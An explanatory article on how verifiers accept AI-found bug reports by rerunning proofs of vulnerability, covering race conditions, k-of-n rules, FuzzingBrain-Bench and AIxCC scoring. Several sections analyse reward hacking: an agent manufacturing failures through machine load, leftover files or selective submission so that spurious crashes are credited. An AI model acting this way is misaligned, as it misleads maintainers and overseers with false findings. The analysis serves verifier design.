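# Spurious Intermittent Failures and Retry-Based Acceptance of AI Bug Reports

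## Why bug finders must show a failure, and why some real bugs fail only sometimes

An intermittent failure is a program failure that appears in some runs and not in others, although whoever runs the program changes nothing on purpose. Some intermittent failures come from real defects, while others are spurious, for example because a time limit expired on a slow machine or somebody arranged the failure. Telling the two apart has become a practical problem because AI systems now search for software bugs in large numbers, and the usual way to check a finding is to rerun the evidence and see whether the program fails. A checker that accepts evidence that makes the program fail in only some reruns (a k-of-n rule, which requires at least k failures in n runs) can credit a spurious failure as a bug.

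### From a suspicion to a crash

An agent is an AI system that uses tools to read files and run commands, then uses the output to choose its next step. The program it searches for bugs is the target. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic sets up such a search. The team puts the target and its source code in a container (an isolated software environment) with no internet connection, and prompts the model with a paragraph that essentially asks it to find a vulnerability. The model reads code, forms a hypothesis about where the program might go wrong, runs the program to test the hypothesis, and repeats. It finishes by either stating that no bug exists or writing a bug report with an exploit that demonstrates the bug and steps to reproduce it. To spread the search over a large project, the team points each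 copy of the agent at a different file. About a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings.

A model can easily write the text of such a report, and a wrong report can read as well as a right one. In 2025 the researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's model o3 to look for bugs in the Linux kernel's file-sharing server. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Willison, 2025) reports that o3 found a previously unknown bug in one run out of 100, and that Heelan estimated the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50. Models have improved a great deal since then, but somebody still has to sort the reports. Carlini and colleagues pass each one to another copy of the model to judge whether the bug is real and interesting, then pay security contractors to validate it by hand before any maintainer sees it.

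Checkers therefore ask for a proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input or script submitted to show that a bug can be triggered. *Execution-State-Aware LLM Reasoning for Automated Proof-of-Vulnerability Generation* (Li, Che and colleagues, 2026) defines a PoV as an input that triggers the vulnerability "deterministically". DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge for autonomous bug-finding systems from 2023 to 2025. The competition also asked for inputs that trigger bugs reproducibly, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026). Both definitions suit bugs that fail every time, as many do.

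One such bug, the example Li and colleagues use, is in the multimedia framework GPAC. The PoV is an MP4 video file, which consists of nested units called boxes. This file's combination of boxes makes GPAC merge fragments of video. The harness, the small program that feeds a submitted input to the target, is little more than a command line here. GPAC parses the file and allocates a small object describing a group of samples on the heap, the region from which a program requests memory as it runs. During the merging, a comparison function receives a pointer to this object and treats it, without any check, as a pointer to a box, which has a different layout. Another function then reads fields to calculate the size of the supposed box, but the positions where a real box would have those fields are beyond the end of the object. The result is a heap out-of-bounds read.

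On an ordinary build, the read may return whatever bytes are there, and GPAC may keep running. A sanitizer makes the error visible by having the compiler add runtime checks for out-of-bounds access, uninitialised memory and similar errors. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains that when one of these checks detects an error, the sanitizer issues a crash report with a full stack trace, which lists the function calls that led to the error. For the GPAC file, the crash occurs in the function that computes the size of a box, but the mistake itself, the unchecked conversion of the pointer, is earlier in the chain of calls.

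The last part is the verifier, the system that reruns the PoV and decides whether to credit it. Li and colleagues count a PoV as successful if the sanitizer reports a crash whose type and location match the known vulnerability. In CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 historical vulnerabilities, Wang and colleagues run each PoV on two builds of the target, one from before the developers' fix and one from after. If only the older build crashes, the crash can be attributed to the bug that the fix removed. A newly discovered bug has no known crash to match and no fix to compare against, so the verifier has to judge from rerunning the PoV on the current build.

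For memory errors this works well. Carlini and colleagues write that tools like AddressSanitizer, the most common sanitizer of this type, "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations", and they report that all 112 bugs they sent to the makers of Firefox proved real. The figure is Anthropic's own, and it concerns a class of bugs that the team chose partly because they are easy to verify. A sanitizer report also establishes only that an error occurred in one run on one machine, and if the error does not recur in the next run, the sanitizer reports nothing.

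### Where nondeterminism comes from

The GPAC bug depends on the contents of one file. Many programs also depend on things other than their input, and any of these can make two runs differ.

Thread scheduling is the best-known case. A thread is one of several sequences of instructions that a program carries out at the same time. The operating system chooses which thread runs when, so their relative order changes from run to run. Modern systems also place a program's memory at different addresses in each run, partly as a defence against attackers, so a stray read that hits valid memory in one run may hit an unmapped address in the next. Code that consults a clock can behave differently on a slow machine, for example when it waits half a second for a reply and then continues whether or not it has arrived. Network replies arrive late or get lost. Earlier runs leave behind temporary files, cached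 data or kernel objects that can affect later runs.

Syzbot continuously fuzzes the Linux kernel, which means it runs the kernel on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. According to Google's documentation, syzbot tries to attach a reproducer to every bug it reports but sometimes cannot. Some crashes come from subtle races between threads, and others from state that the kernel accumulated over time. Some are coincidences, as when an arbitrary integer in the input happens to match the identifier of an existing kernel object. For a reproducer that exits quickly, the documentation recommends running it several times or in a loop.

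### A race between two threads

A race condition is a defect in which the outcome depends on the order in which threads reach certain steps. OSV's *CVE-2023-52480* (2024), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, describes a small one in ksmbd, the Linux file-sharing server in which o3 found its bug. The server keeps a record, a session, for each client that has logged in. Stripped down, two threads handle the same session as follows:

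- Thread A serves a request. In step A1 it looks the session up in a table and obtains a pointer to it; in step A2 it writes the current time into the session through that pointer.
- Thread B expires the session. In step B1 it removes the session from the table; in step B2 it frees the session's memory, so that the system can reuse it for something else.

Each thread takes its own steps in order, but nothing fixes the order between the threads. That leaves six possible sequences.

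| Sequence | Result |
|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 | A finishes before B starts. No error. |
| A1, B1, A2, B2 | The session has left the table, but its memory is still valid. No error. |
| A1, B1, B2, A2 | A writes to memory that B has already freed. |
| Any of the three that begin with B1 | A finds no session in the table and stops. No error. |

Only one sequence produces the error, which programmers call a use after free. Its probability is usually far below one in six, because it depends on timing. Let w be the time between A1 and A2, and d the time between B1 and B2. Suppose that B1 falls at a random moment within an interval of length T that contains the whole of A's gap. The error occurs if B1 comes after A1 and B2 comes before A2, so B1 has to fall within the first w − d of the gap. The failure rate p, the probability that one run fails, is then

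p = (w − d) / T, if w is greater than d, and zero otherwise.

With a gap of 5 microseconds for A, 1 microsecond for B and an interval of 1,000 microseconds, p is 0.4%, or one run in 250. If the operating system pauses thread A for 100 microseconds between its two steps, as it might on a busy machine, the gap grows to 105 microseconds and p rises to 10.4%, even though the defect in the code is the same.

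On an ordinary build, chance also affects whether the failure is visible, because a write into freed memory may do no visible harm unless something else has started to use that memory. A sanitizer largely removes this second source of chance by flagging the bad access itself. It doesn't cause the bad sequence, but its instrumentation slows the program down, which may change how often the sequence occurs. The kernel developers fixed the bug with a lock that keeps lookup and expiry from overlapping.

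Ksmbd has had several races of this kind. In OSV's *CVE-2025-37924* (2025), the danger arises after one thread frees a user record and before it clears the pointer to that record. OSV's *CVE-2025-37899* (2025) describes the bug that o3 found, in which one connection logs off and frees the record while another connection's handler may still be using it. Claude Mythos Preview later found another, which Anthropic's *ANT-2026-14WRNADB* (2026) describes as a use after free that occurs when a client logs off on one connection while requests on another are still in progress. Anthropic reported it to the kernel's security team on 5 March 2026, and the fix entered the main kernel on 18 March. The entry says the bug was found by static analysis, which examines code without running it, and lists it as "not yet dynamically reproduced", with no trigger input. It doesn't mention any attempt to trigger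 the race, so the lack of a trigger input is poor evidence that the race is hard to trigger. The case does show that kernel developers can act on a finding that a verifier requiring a crash would reject.

### Flaky tests and the checker's dilemma

Software developers have long had the same problem with flaky tests, which pass in some runs and fail in others although the code has not changed. *Exploring Code Analysis* (2023) adds "under identical conditions" to the definition, which can only mean that the conditions the developer controls are identical. Something else differed between the runs, even if it was only the order in which two threads ran.

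Most lists of what makes tests flaky put concurrency first. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in JavaScript* (Hashemi, Tahir and Rasheed, 2022) analysed 452 code changes and found that concurrency was the dominant cause, ahead of differences between operating systems and unstable networks. In *A Preliminary Study of Fixed Flaky Tests in Rust Projects on GitHub* (2025), 33.9% of the 53 repaired tests had failed because of asynchronous waits, where a test typically moves on before an operation has finished, and 24.5% because of other concurrency faults. *A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers* (2022) cautions that studies of this type count repairs, and developers may not repair the causes they meet most often. One study that reran tests to identify the flaky ones found that networking and randomness were the most common causes.

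For a verifier, it matters more where the fault lies. *Understanding Flaky Tests* (2019) had developers classify 200 flaky tests they had fixed. In 34% of the concurrency cases, the repair meant examining the production code as well as the test. In the asynchronous waiting cases, the fault was always in the test. An intermittent failure can therefore come from a defect in the program or in the code that tests it, such as a PoV script and its harness, and the intermittence alone does not show which.

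*An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021) examined 23,907 bugs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, and classified 3,139 of them (13%) as flaky, a conservative count because of the method used. The rate was 30% for timeouts, 20% for out-of-memory errors and, by subtraction, about 8% for everything else. Timeouts and out-of-memory errors are the failures that depend most directly on the machine's speed and memory.

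ClusterFuzz, the software behind OSS-Fuzz, usually ignores a crash that it cannot reproduce, but it files a bug if the crash occurs very often. Google's *Fixing a bug* suggests that a developer who cannot reproduce the crash consistently should write a speculative fix based on the stack trace and wait. ClusterFuzz closes the bug after two weeks without the crash.

A verifier that rewards findings is less able to delay its decision. If it requires a crash in every run, it will reject real races that crash only sometimes. A race with a crash probability p of 10% per run crashes in three out of three runs only once in a thousand attempts. If the verifier requires a crash in only some runs, it will accept real races more often, but it will also accept failures caused by an overloaded machine, a lost network reply or a leftover file, because it counts failures without checking their causes.

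### A submitter that adapts to the rule

ClusterFuzz's compromise is workable partly because a fuzzer isn't rewarded for flakiness, so spurious crashes occur only as often as the machines happen to produce them. This may not be true of an AI agent, since its developers may train it on the verifier's decisions or keep only the attempts that the verifier accepts.

Reward hacking is earning the reward by exploiting a flaw in how success is measured instead of doing the task. It requires no intention to deceive. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, a verifier scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a spurious failure scores as well as a real race and is easier to produce, training favours the spurious failure. Submitting many reports can have a similar effect even without training. If a rule wrongly accepts 1% of worthless submissions, a thousand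 of them will yield about ten false bugs.

Unlike a fuzzer, an agent runs commands in the environment where the target runs, and it may write the script that serves as its PoV. It can therefore influence several sources of nondeterminism, such as machine load, timing and leftover files. A verifier that counts crashes may be unable to distinguish a failure the agent caused this way from a rare race.

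Tightening the rule would also remove an agent's incentive to look for races, because a race that crashes one run in ten would earn no reward. Further training would then steer the agent towards bugs that crash every time. The 13% from OSS-Fuzz is therefore a weak guide to what a verifier should expect from agents under either rule, since no submitter had tailored those crashes to an acceptance rule.

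## Acceptance by repeated runs: how k-of-n rules work and what they measure

A verifier that reruns a PoV must set in advance how many times to run it (n) and how many failures to require (k). Whether the PoV is accepted then depends on its failure rate p, which is unknown and which the agent may be able to influence.

### The acceptance probability

Suppose that every run fails with the same probability p, and that the result of one run has no effect on the others. Any particular sequence of i failures and n − i passes then has probability pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ. There are C(n, i) such sequences, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. The verifier accepts k failures or more, so the probability that it accepts the PoV is

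A = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n.

If a PoV triggers a failure in 30% of runs, a 3-of-3 rule accepts it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. A 3-of-10 rule rejects it when fewer than three runs fail. The probability of no failures in ten runs is 2.8%, of exactly one 12.1%, and of exactly two 23.3%, which leaves about 62% for acceptance. A 1-of-10 rule rejects the PoV only if all ten runs pass, so it accepts about 97% of the time.

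| Failure rate p | 3-of-3 | 3-of-10 | 1-of-10 | 1-of-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 7.0% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 2.7% | 62% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 95% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 73% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Catching a rare race takes many runs. The ksmbd race in the earlier example crashed one run in 250 on a quiet machine. A rule that asks for a single crash needs 748 runs to catch it with 95% probability, which takes about 12 minutes at one second per run. But more runs also make an environmental failure more likely, meaning one caused by the conditions of the run, without a defect in the target and without anyone arranging it. If the test machines produce such a failure once in a thousand runs, the same rule accepts a harmless input 53% of the time.

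Raising k along with n fixes this, but verification takes longer. With 5,000 runs and a threshold of 12 failures, the verifier would accept the race about 98% of the time and the harmless input about 0.5% of the time, and each submission would take almost an hour and a half. Choosing k properly also requires knowing the rate of environmental failures, which this example supplies but a designer may not know.

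The formula also depends on its two assumptions, and reruns on one machine easily break both. The runs share the machine's load, its free memory and whatever the previous run left behind. Suppose the verifier's machine is overloaded in 30% of its sessions, and that a PoV fails in every run of an overloaded session and in no run of any other. Its average failure rate is 30%, as before. A 3-of-3 rule now accepts it 30% of the time, where the formula gives 2.7%, and a 1-of-10 rule also accepts it 30% of the time, where the formula gives 97%. All runs in a session give the same result, so ten runs contain no more information than one. Statistical tests can detect this kind of dependence if the verifier spreads its runs over several sessions and records which session each run belongs to.

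### What the count measures

Under the two assumptions, the share of failed runs estimates p, but only roughly when n is small. Three failures in ten runs give a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%. Thirty failures in a hundred runs narrow it to between 21% and 40%. Even three crashes in three runs don't show that a bug crashes every time, since a PoV with a 37% failure rate would crash in all three runs about 5% of the time.

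The estimate applies only to the conditions under which the verifier ran the PoV. A 3-of-10 rule would accept the ksmbd race in fewer than one in 100,000 submissions on the quiet machine, but in 7.7% of submissions on the busy one, where the race causes a failure in 10.4% of runs. If a verifier publishes only "accepted" or "rejected", readers can't tell how much of the result is due to the target and how much to the verifier's machines.

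The count contains even less information about the cause. Suppose three of ten runs fail. The cause could be a genuine race, or the failure could be manufactured, meaning that the submitter introduced the cause and presented it as a defect in the target. If both explanations imply a failure rate of 30%, the probability of exactly three failures in ten runs is 26.7% under either, so the result doesn't favor one over the other. Another ten thousand runs would measure the rate very precisely without changing the relative odds of the two explanations.

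Counting failures helps when the possible explanations predict different failure rates. It helps rule out accidents, because an environmental failure that affects one run in a thousand will rarely occur three times in a row on an otherwise sound machine. But a submitter who controls the cause of a failure usually has some control over its rate too, and the rate then can't show which explanation is correct.

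A stricter rule can increase the bias toward manufactured failures. If a genuine race condition fails in 10% of runs and a manufactured failure occurs in 90%, a 3-of-3 rule accepts the race condition 0.1% of the time and the manufactured failure 73% of the time, a ratio of 729 to 1. Under a 1-of-10 rule, the ratio is about 1.5 to 1.

### Three crashes out of three with one signature

*FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of bug discovery, uses a 3-of-3 rule with a further condition. It has 77 challenges from 43 open-source projects in C, C++ and Java. In each challenge, a model gets a project's source code and a harness built with a sanitizer, inside a container, and is asked to trigger as many distinct crashes as it can. The model submits each candidate input through a tool that runs it on the harness three times and returns the raw output. Unlike CyberGym,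 the benchmark has no repaired build for comparison, so a model can earn credit for a bug that nobody has recorded, and acceptance depends mostly on the reruns.

All three runs must crash, and the added condition is that the crashes must have the same signature, a short description used to tell crashes apart. In this benchmark, a signature consists of the type of fault and the names of up to three functions from the stack trace, excluding functions that belong to the sanitizer, the system libraries or the harness. A candidate earns nothing if only some of the runs crash, which is labeled flaky_rounds, or if all three crash but the signatures differ, which is labeled flaky_location.

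This makes the rule stricter than the 3-of-3 formula suggests. Suppose a PoV crashes in every run, with either of two equally likely signatures. All three signatures match in two of the eight possible outcomes, so the verifier accepts the PoV 25% of the time. With three equally likely signatures, it accepts one time in nine. In general, the acceptance probability is p³ multiplied by the sum of the cubes of the signatures' shares.

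Sheng and colleagues give the example of a candidate that crashed the program in every run but received no credit. It causes several functions to call one another in a cycle until they exhaust the stack, the memory in which a program keeps track of its unfinished function calls. The program dies at whichever function makes the last call. Because the crashes occurred at different positions in the same cycle, the candidate received the label flaky_location. This is about as good as evidence of a defect from reruns can get, since the program fails every time for what is plainly the same reason. The rule doesn't reject every bug of this kind, as two of the 77 challenges come from uncontrolled recursion and their reference PoVs passed the same check.

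The benchmark filters out most genuine races before any model is tested. Sheng and colleagues ran the reference PoV of every candidate challenge three times and discarded the challenge unless all three runs crashed in the same way, which rarely happens with an intermittent race. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the three models they tested, triggered crashes in 60 of the 77 challenges, but that figure measures its ability to find stable crashes and doesn't show how well it finds races.

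A verifier can report unstable candidates separately instead of discarding them. When ClusterFuzz does report a crash that it cannot reproduce, the report has the label "Unreproducible", according to Chromium's *Reproducing libFuzzer and AFL crashes*. Developers then know what sort of evidence the report contains. A benchmark could likewise publish its flaky_rounds cases in a separate column without changing the main score. This would at least show whether a model is finding races that the rule discards.

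The strict rule can also accept spurious failures. The benchmark includes timeouts and out-of-memory errors among its targets, and each challenge runs on a single machine. If that machine is overloaded for a minute, all three runs may time out with the same signature. Sheng and colleagues keep the harness binary and the grading settings out of the model's reach, mainly so that the model cannot fuzz the graded harness directly. This also prevents the simplest forms of tampering, but it does not by itself separate the graded runs from other work on the same machine. A designer who copies the arrangement would have to limit interference from that work separately.

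The signature does not identify the cause of a crash. Sheng and colleagues write that the representation "favors stability over root-cause identification", because determining whether two crashes have the same underlying defect takes manual analysis. One defect that the program reaches by two routes can count as two findings. Three identical signatures establish that the program failed in the same place each time, but a manufactured failure that recurs consistently would also produce them.

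### A hundred runs in the AI Cyber Challenge

At the other extreme, the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge required PoVs to "reliably reproduce the crash" (DARPA, *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide*, 2025). Zhang and colleagues report that the organizers ran each PoV 100 times by default.

Zhang and colleagues mention the number because of a bug in systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux systems. The PoV for this bug doesn't crash the program on the first execution but does on the second. Teams whose systems ran each PoV only once therefore discarded valid PoVs. The bug involves a dangling pointer, which holds the address of memory that the program has already freed. This would explain why the crash comes on the second execution if the first leaves the pointer behind and the second uses it.

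The systemd bug shows how the assumption of a constant p can fail. The failure rate is zero on the first execution and close to one on the second, so an average of the two describes neither. The result also depends on what counts as a run. Repeating the input inside one process keeps the memory left over from the first execution, while starting a fresh process each time may never trigger the crash, however large n is. Leftover state is also a common source of environmental failures, so a designer who allows it in order to catch bugs like this one will also accept some spurious failures.

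The figure of 100 may come from a common setting. Chromium's command for reproducing a crash runs the input 100 times in libFuzzer, a widely used fuzzing engine, all inside one process. DARPA evaluated all PoVs with the same engine. Neither document connects the two, but the connection would fit the systemd case. Readers can check the exact procedure in AIxCC's *Open Source Archive*, which has the code of the system that received submissions in the final round.

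LibFuzzer stops at the first crash, so if the organizers used it this way and required nothing more, the rule was effectively 1-of-100. A PoV that causes a crash in 3% of runs would then pass 95% of the time, which is a loose standard for "reliably". A race that crashes in one run out of ten would almost certainly earn credit in the AI Cyber Challenge under that rule, but would earn it in FuzzingBrain-Bench only once in a thousand submissions. If two AI systems are tested under different rules like these, the difference in their bug counts partly reflects the difference in the rules.

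The competition limited manufactured failures by restricting what a team could submit as a PoV. A team submitted only the bytes of an input, the name of a harness and a few build options from a permitted list. The organizers built the target and ran the input themselves, so a team could not use a script to prepare the environment. A PoV also had to demonstrate a problem in the target's source code, not just in the harness. These restrictions probably did more to prevent manufactured failures than the number of reruns did, but they also excluded bugs that need two programs to interact, such as a client that logs off while another connection is busy.

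DARPA did not require a sanitizer to cause the crash. Timeouts and out-of-memory errors also counted as crashes, according to *Two-year Recap* by lkmidas, a core member of the finalist team 42-b3yond-6ug. An input that is merely slow can therefore pass such a rule on one machine and fail it on another.

### Submitting again

So far the agent has submitted each PoV once. If it can submit as often as it likes, we need to consider the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If the verifier accepts a worthless submission with probability a, the chance that it accepts at least one in m independent attempts is 1 − (1 − a)ᵐ. When a is 3%, that chance is 78% for 50 attempts.

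Even a carefully chosen rule can accept a spurious failure 3% of the time. A 3-of-10 rule does so at about that rate when the failure occurs in 7% of runs. To bring the chance of acceptance over 50 attempts back down to 3%, the verifier has to lower a, the chance per attempt, to about 0.06%. With ten runs, this means requiring five failures instead of three. The stricter rule also accepts fewer genuine bugs. A race that fails in 30% of runs is now accepted 15% of the time, down from 62%.

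Pooling the results works better where possible. If the agent submits the same PoV 50 times, the verifier can treat the 50 batches as one series of 500 runs and require 150 failures in total. A failure with a rate of 7% would produce about 35. The agent can defeat pooling by exact input by changing a few irrelevant bytes in each submission, so the verifier should pool by crash signature instead. Pooling works less well for timeouts. Zhang and colleagues found that the crash signatures of timeouts are hard to tell apart, so a verifier may combine several separate bugs into one series.

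An agent with its own copy of the harness can also retry without the verifier noticing, by trying a thousand inputs and submitting only the few that happened to fail. This selection gains nothing if the failures are independent, because the verifier runs each input afresh. But if they depend on something that persists, such as a slow disk or a leftover file on shared machines, the selected inputs are more likely to fail again when the verifier runs them. A false-acceptance rate measured on unselected inputs will then underestimate the rate for these submissions.

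In FuzzingBrain-Bench, every submission returns a result immediately, and the score counts only distinct crash signatures, up to three per challenge, weighted by difficulty. The only penalty for a rejected candidate is therefore the time and turns the model spent on it. This design suits a benchmark meant to encourage exploration, but it would be risky for a bounty programme or for training.

### The accuracy multiplier

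The AI Cyber Challenge put a price on rejected submissions. DARPA multiplied a team's whole score for a challenge, including its points for repairs, by

AM = 1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the number of accurate submissions divided by the number of accurate and inaccurate ones together. A PoV that did not reproduce counted as inaccurate. A second PoV for a bug that the team had already demonstrated counted as neither.

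| Share of accurate submissions r | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.9999 |
| 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 0.40 | 0.87 |
| 0.25 | 0.68 |
| 0.10 | 0.34 |

Because of the fourth power, the first few failed submissions barely lower a team's score. Suppose a team has nine accepted PoVs worth two points each, no other submissions in the challenge, and a doubtful PoV with a 3% chance of acceptance. If it submits the PoV and fails, r falls to 0.9 and the team loses 0.002 of its 18 points. If it succeeds, it gains two points. The expected gain is about 0.06 points, so submitting is worthwhile. After three such failures, a fourth attempt is no longer worthwhile, because another failure would lower the score by about 0.09 points. Fifty failures would remove a little more than half the team's score. The multiplier therefore discourages teams from submitting many doubtful PoVs, but not from submitting a few. DARPA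 presumably intended this, since it stated that the multiplier should discourage brute-force approaches.

Theori, one of the finalist teams, lost 16.3 points to penalties and finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, which lost 0.6. Zhang and colleagues found that Theori would have finished ahead of Trail of Bits without the penalties. Incorrect patches probably caused much of Theori's loss, since fewer than a third of its patches were correct. The rule also affected how teams handled PoVs. lkmidas describes a component of his team's system that reran every crash to remove false ones and group the rest by bug. Teams that checked too strictly also lost points, as the systemd bug showed, because a discarded PoV scores nothing.

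The multiplier penalizes unreliable submissions, but a manufactured crash that reproduces avoids the penalty and even raises the multiplier, because r counts reproduction as accuracy. Suppose a team submits four PoVs and only one reproduces. Then r is 0.25, and the multiplier reduces the two points for the valid PoV to 1.37. If the other three were manufactured failures that reproduced as three separate bugs, r would be 1 and the team would have eight points.

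In addition to the scoring formula, DARPA's guide provides for audits after the round, including human review, and states that exploiting the scoring algorithm without addressing vulnerabilities is against the spirit of the competition. People could review what had happened because there were only seven teams and one scored round. When a verifier scores millions of attempts during training, people can't review most of them in a comparable way.

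### When a false claim pays

The gambles in the last example follow a more general rule. Let R be the reward for an accepted claim and c the cost of preparing and submitting it. A false claim pays on average if its chance of acceptance a satisfies

aR > c.

If the reward is $1,000 and a submission costs $5, a false claim is profitable on average if its chance of acceptance exceeds 0.5%. At a false-acceptance rate of 3%, the average profit is $25 per false claim.

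Economists apply the same reasoning to a company that pays for a drug trial and profits if the regulator approves the drug. A conventional statistical test fixes the false-acceptance rate at a customary level, often 5%, regardless of who submits the claim. If submitters are self-interested, the rate should be below c/R. Submitters who know their claims are worthless then lose money on average by submitting them, and the verifier doesn't need to know how many such submitters there are. A larger reward requires a stricter test. A $100,000 bounty with the same $5 submission cost would require a false-acceptance rate below 0.005%, which hardly any k-of-n rule can achieve without rejecting nearly all genuine races.

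Designers can also charge for rejected claims. With a penalty L for each rejection, a false claim pays if

aR − (1 − a)L > c.

If the verifier accepts 3% of random junk reports, a $26 penalty for each rejection is enough to make submitting them unprofitable. A manufactured failure that the verifier accepts 90% of the time is rarely rejected, so the penalty would have to be $8,950 to have the same effect. With that penalty, an honest submitter reporting a genuine race that fails in 30% of runs would lose about $2,800 on average, because a 3-of-10 rule would accept the report only 62% of the time. A penalty large enough to deter reliable false failures would therefore deter honest reports of unreliable real ones first.

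For an agent in training, c may be close to zero, because developers rarely deduct computing time from the reward. If false claims also carry no penalty, submitting one has a higher expected reward than submitting nothing whenever a is above zero. The comparison with honest work matters more. Suppose an honest search finds a genuine race in 5% of attempts, and a 3-of-10 rule accepts the race 62% of the time. The average reward per attempt is then 3.1% of R. Submitting junk with a false-acceptance rate of 3% yields almost the same reward with much less effort. A manufactured failure that is accepted 90% of the time yields 29 times as much as the honest search, so training would reinforce it if the agent ever came across it.

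The figures change if the penalty depends on an audit of accepted claims. Suppose the verifier's owner identifies one in ten of the accepted false claims and makes the submitter forfeit a total of F, including the reward. Manufacturing a failure stops being profitable once F reaches just under $10,000. An honest submitter never pays F, however erratic the race, as long as the auditors can recognise a genuine bug. Rerunning the PoV more often won't help them do that, so they need a definition of a genuine intermittent failure that doesn't depend on reruns.

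## What makes an intermittent failure genuine

An auditor who reviews an accepted PoV already knows how often it made the target fail. To judge whether the failure is genuine, the auditor has to find out where the defect is, which conditions trigger it and who brought them about. The definition of a genuine intermittent bug therefore has these clauses:

- Location: the defect lies in the target.
- Conditions: the target is meant to withstand the conditions that trigger the failure.
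- Attacker access (only if the submitter claims a security vulnerability): an attacker can bring those conditions about.

The criteria for a genuine failure don't include the failure rate. A race that crashes one run in 250 can meet all of them, and a PoV that crashes every time doesn't necessarily meet any.

### The clauses in detail

A defect is in the target if developers would have to change the target to make it behave correctly under the same conditions. The lock that fixed the ksmbd race is such a change because it works however busy the machine is. A practical test is to repair only the suspected code and see whether the failure disappears. This test is slow for a rare race, because only hundreds of runs without a crash can show that the repair worked.

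The location clause also needs to define what counts as part of the target. Most programs call other people's libraries, and a program's maintainers may not regard a fault in such a library as theirs. In FuzzingBrain-Bench, Sheng and colleagues count any fault that an input triggers through the harness, including one in a dependency, unless the crash site is in the harness itself.

The conditions clause is necessary because every program relies on some assumptions. A C function that receives a pointer to a block of memory usually can't check the block's size, so it relies on the caller to pass the correct size. Ordinary programs also aren't meant to work with faulty memory chips. But a program with several threads has to work no matter when the operating system pauses one of them, because the system doesn't guarantee when it will do so. Most genuine races satisfy the conditions clause for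 this reason.

A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can trigger. A remote client of ksmbd can't control the kernel's schedule, but it can repeat its requests. If each attempt has a 0.4% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a thousand independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 98%. A bug that only the machine's administrator can trigger may be just as real but of no use to an attacker.

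One way to establish access is to trigger the bug through a program that people use. Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *FuzzAgent* an AI system that fuzzes software libraries using harnesses it writes itself. They examined 21 bugs it had found in libaom, a library for the AV1 video format, and could reach seven through libaom's own command-line tools, with crafted files or arguments. Access to the other fourteen depends on which applications use the library and how they call it.

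Contests sometimes give credit without checking whether an attacker would have the access needed to trigger a bug. Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025) follows an agent trying to make Apache Tika, which extracts text from files, reach outside its intended directory. Tika handled the agent's zip files safely, so the agent switched to tar files and a different harness, which worked. Theori's engineers note that the bug isn't necessarily relevant to security but would have scored in the AI Cyber Challenge if the runtime checks had fired.

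### Environmental and manufactured failures

An environmental failure doesn't satisfy the location clause, and a manufactured failure usually doesn't either. The submitter arranges the cause only in a manufactured failure, but the two kinds can look identical to each other and to a genuine bug.

Suppose a program normally processes a file in 0.4 seconds, and the verifier stops any run after one second. If another user's job slows the machine to a third of its usual speed, the run would take 1.2 seconds, so the verifier records a timeout. This failure is environmental. If the job belongs to the agent instead, and the agent's report blames the program, the failure is manufactured. Now suppose the machine is idle, but the program uses an inefficient algorithm that needs 1.2 seconds for a particular file of the same size. If the program is meant to handle such files within a second, the timeout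 is a genuine bug. The verifier logs the same line in all three cases.

Adding load doesn't make a failure manufactured if the load only makes an existing defect easier to see. If an agent keeps a machine busy so that the ksmbd race causes crashes more often, the missing lock is still the cause, since the repaired program wouldn't crash under the same load. But the agent has to disclose the load, because otherwise the verifier can't judge whether the conditions clause holds.

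### Older classifications of faults

Engineers have classified intermittent faults since at least the 1980s, mostly to recover from them. Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, analysed the failure statistics of a commercial fault-tolerant computer system and observed that faults in production software are often "soft", meaning transient. This helps with recovery, because a system can undo the interrupted transaction, let a backup process take over and try again, and the second attempt will probably succeed. It also makes such bugs hard to confirm, because a verifier who retries the failed operation will probably see it succeed.

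Faults of this sort became known as Heisenbugs, although many programmers use the word more narrowly. In *CMPSCI 691ST*, notes from a university course on computer systems, Uppal (2011) defines a Heisenbug as a bug that disappears or changes when someone tries to debug it. His example is a bug that occurs in an optimised build but not in debug mode, which often clears memory before the program starts. The opposite is a Bohrbug, which occurs consistently under well-defined operations and conditions.

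Uppal adds that these conditions may be unknown. This makes the distinction less sharp, because whether a fault counts as intermittent depends on which conditions the observer controls. The systemd bug from the AI Cyber Challenge looks like a Bohrbug to anyone who knows to run the PoV twice. Even the ksmbd race fails every time if the threads take their steps in the wrong order.

*Whither Generic Recovery from Application Faults?* (Chandra and Chen, 2000) separated faults that depend on the operating environment from faults that don't. It then divided the environment-dependent faults by whether the triggering condition is likely to persist when the program tries again. A full disk usually persists, unlike an unlucky thread schedule. If the condition persists across reruns, all n runs fail together, as on the overloaded machine, violating the k-of-n formula's assumption of independence.

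In *Fighting Bugs*, Grottke and Trivedi (2007) call a fault with complex causes a Mandelbug. The failure either appears long after the program executes the faulty code or depends on indirect factors, such as the timing and order of events or the behaviour of other programs. By this definition, the ksmbd race is a Mandelbug whether or not its behaviour changes under a debugger.

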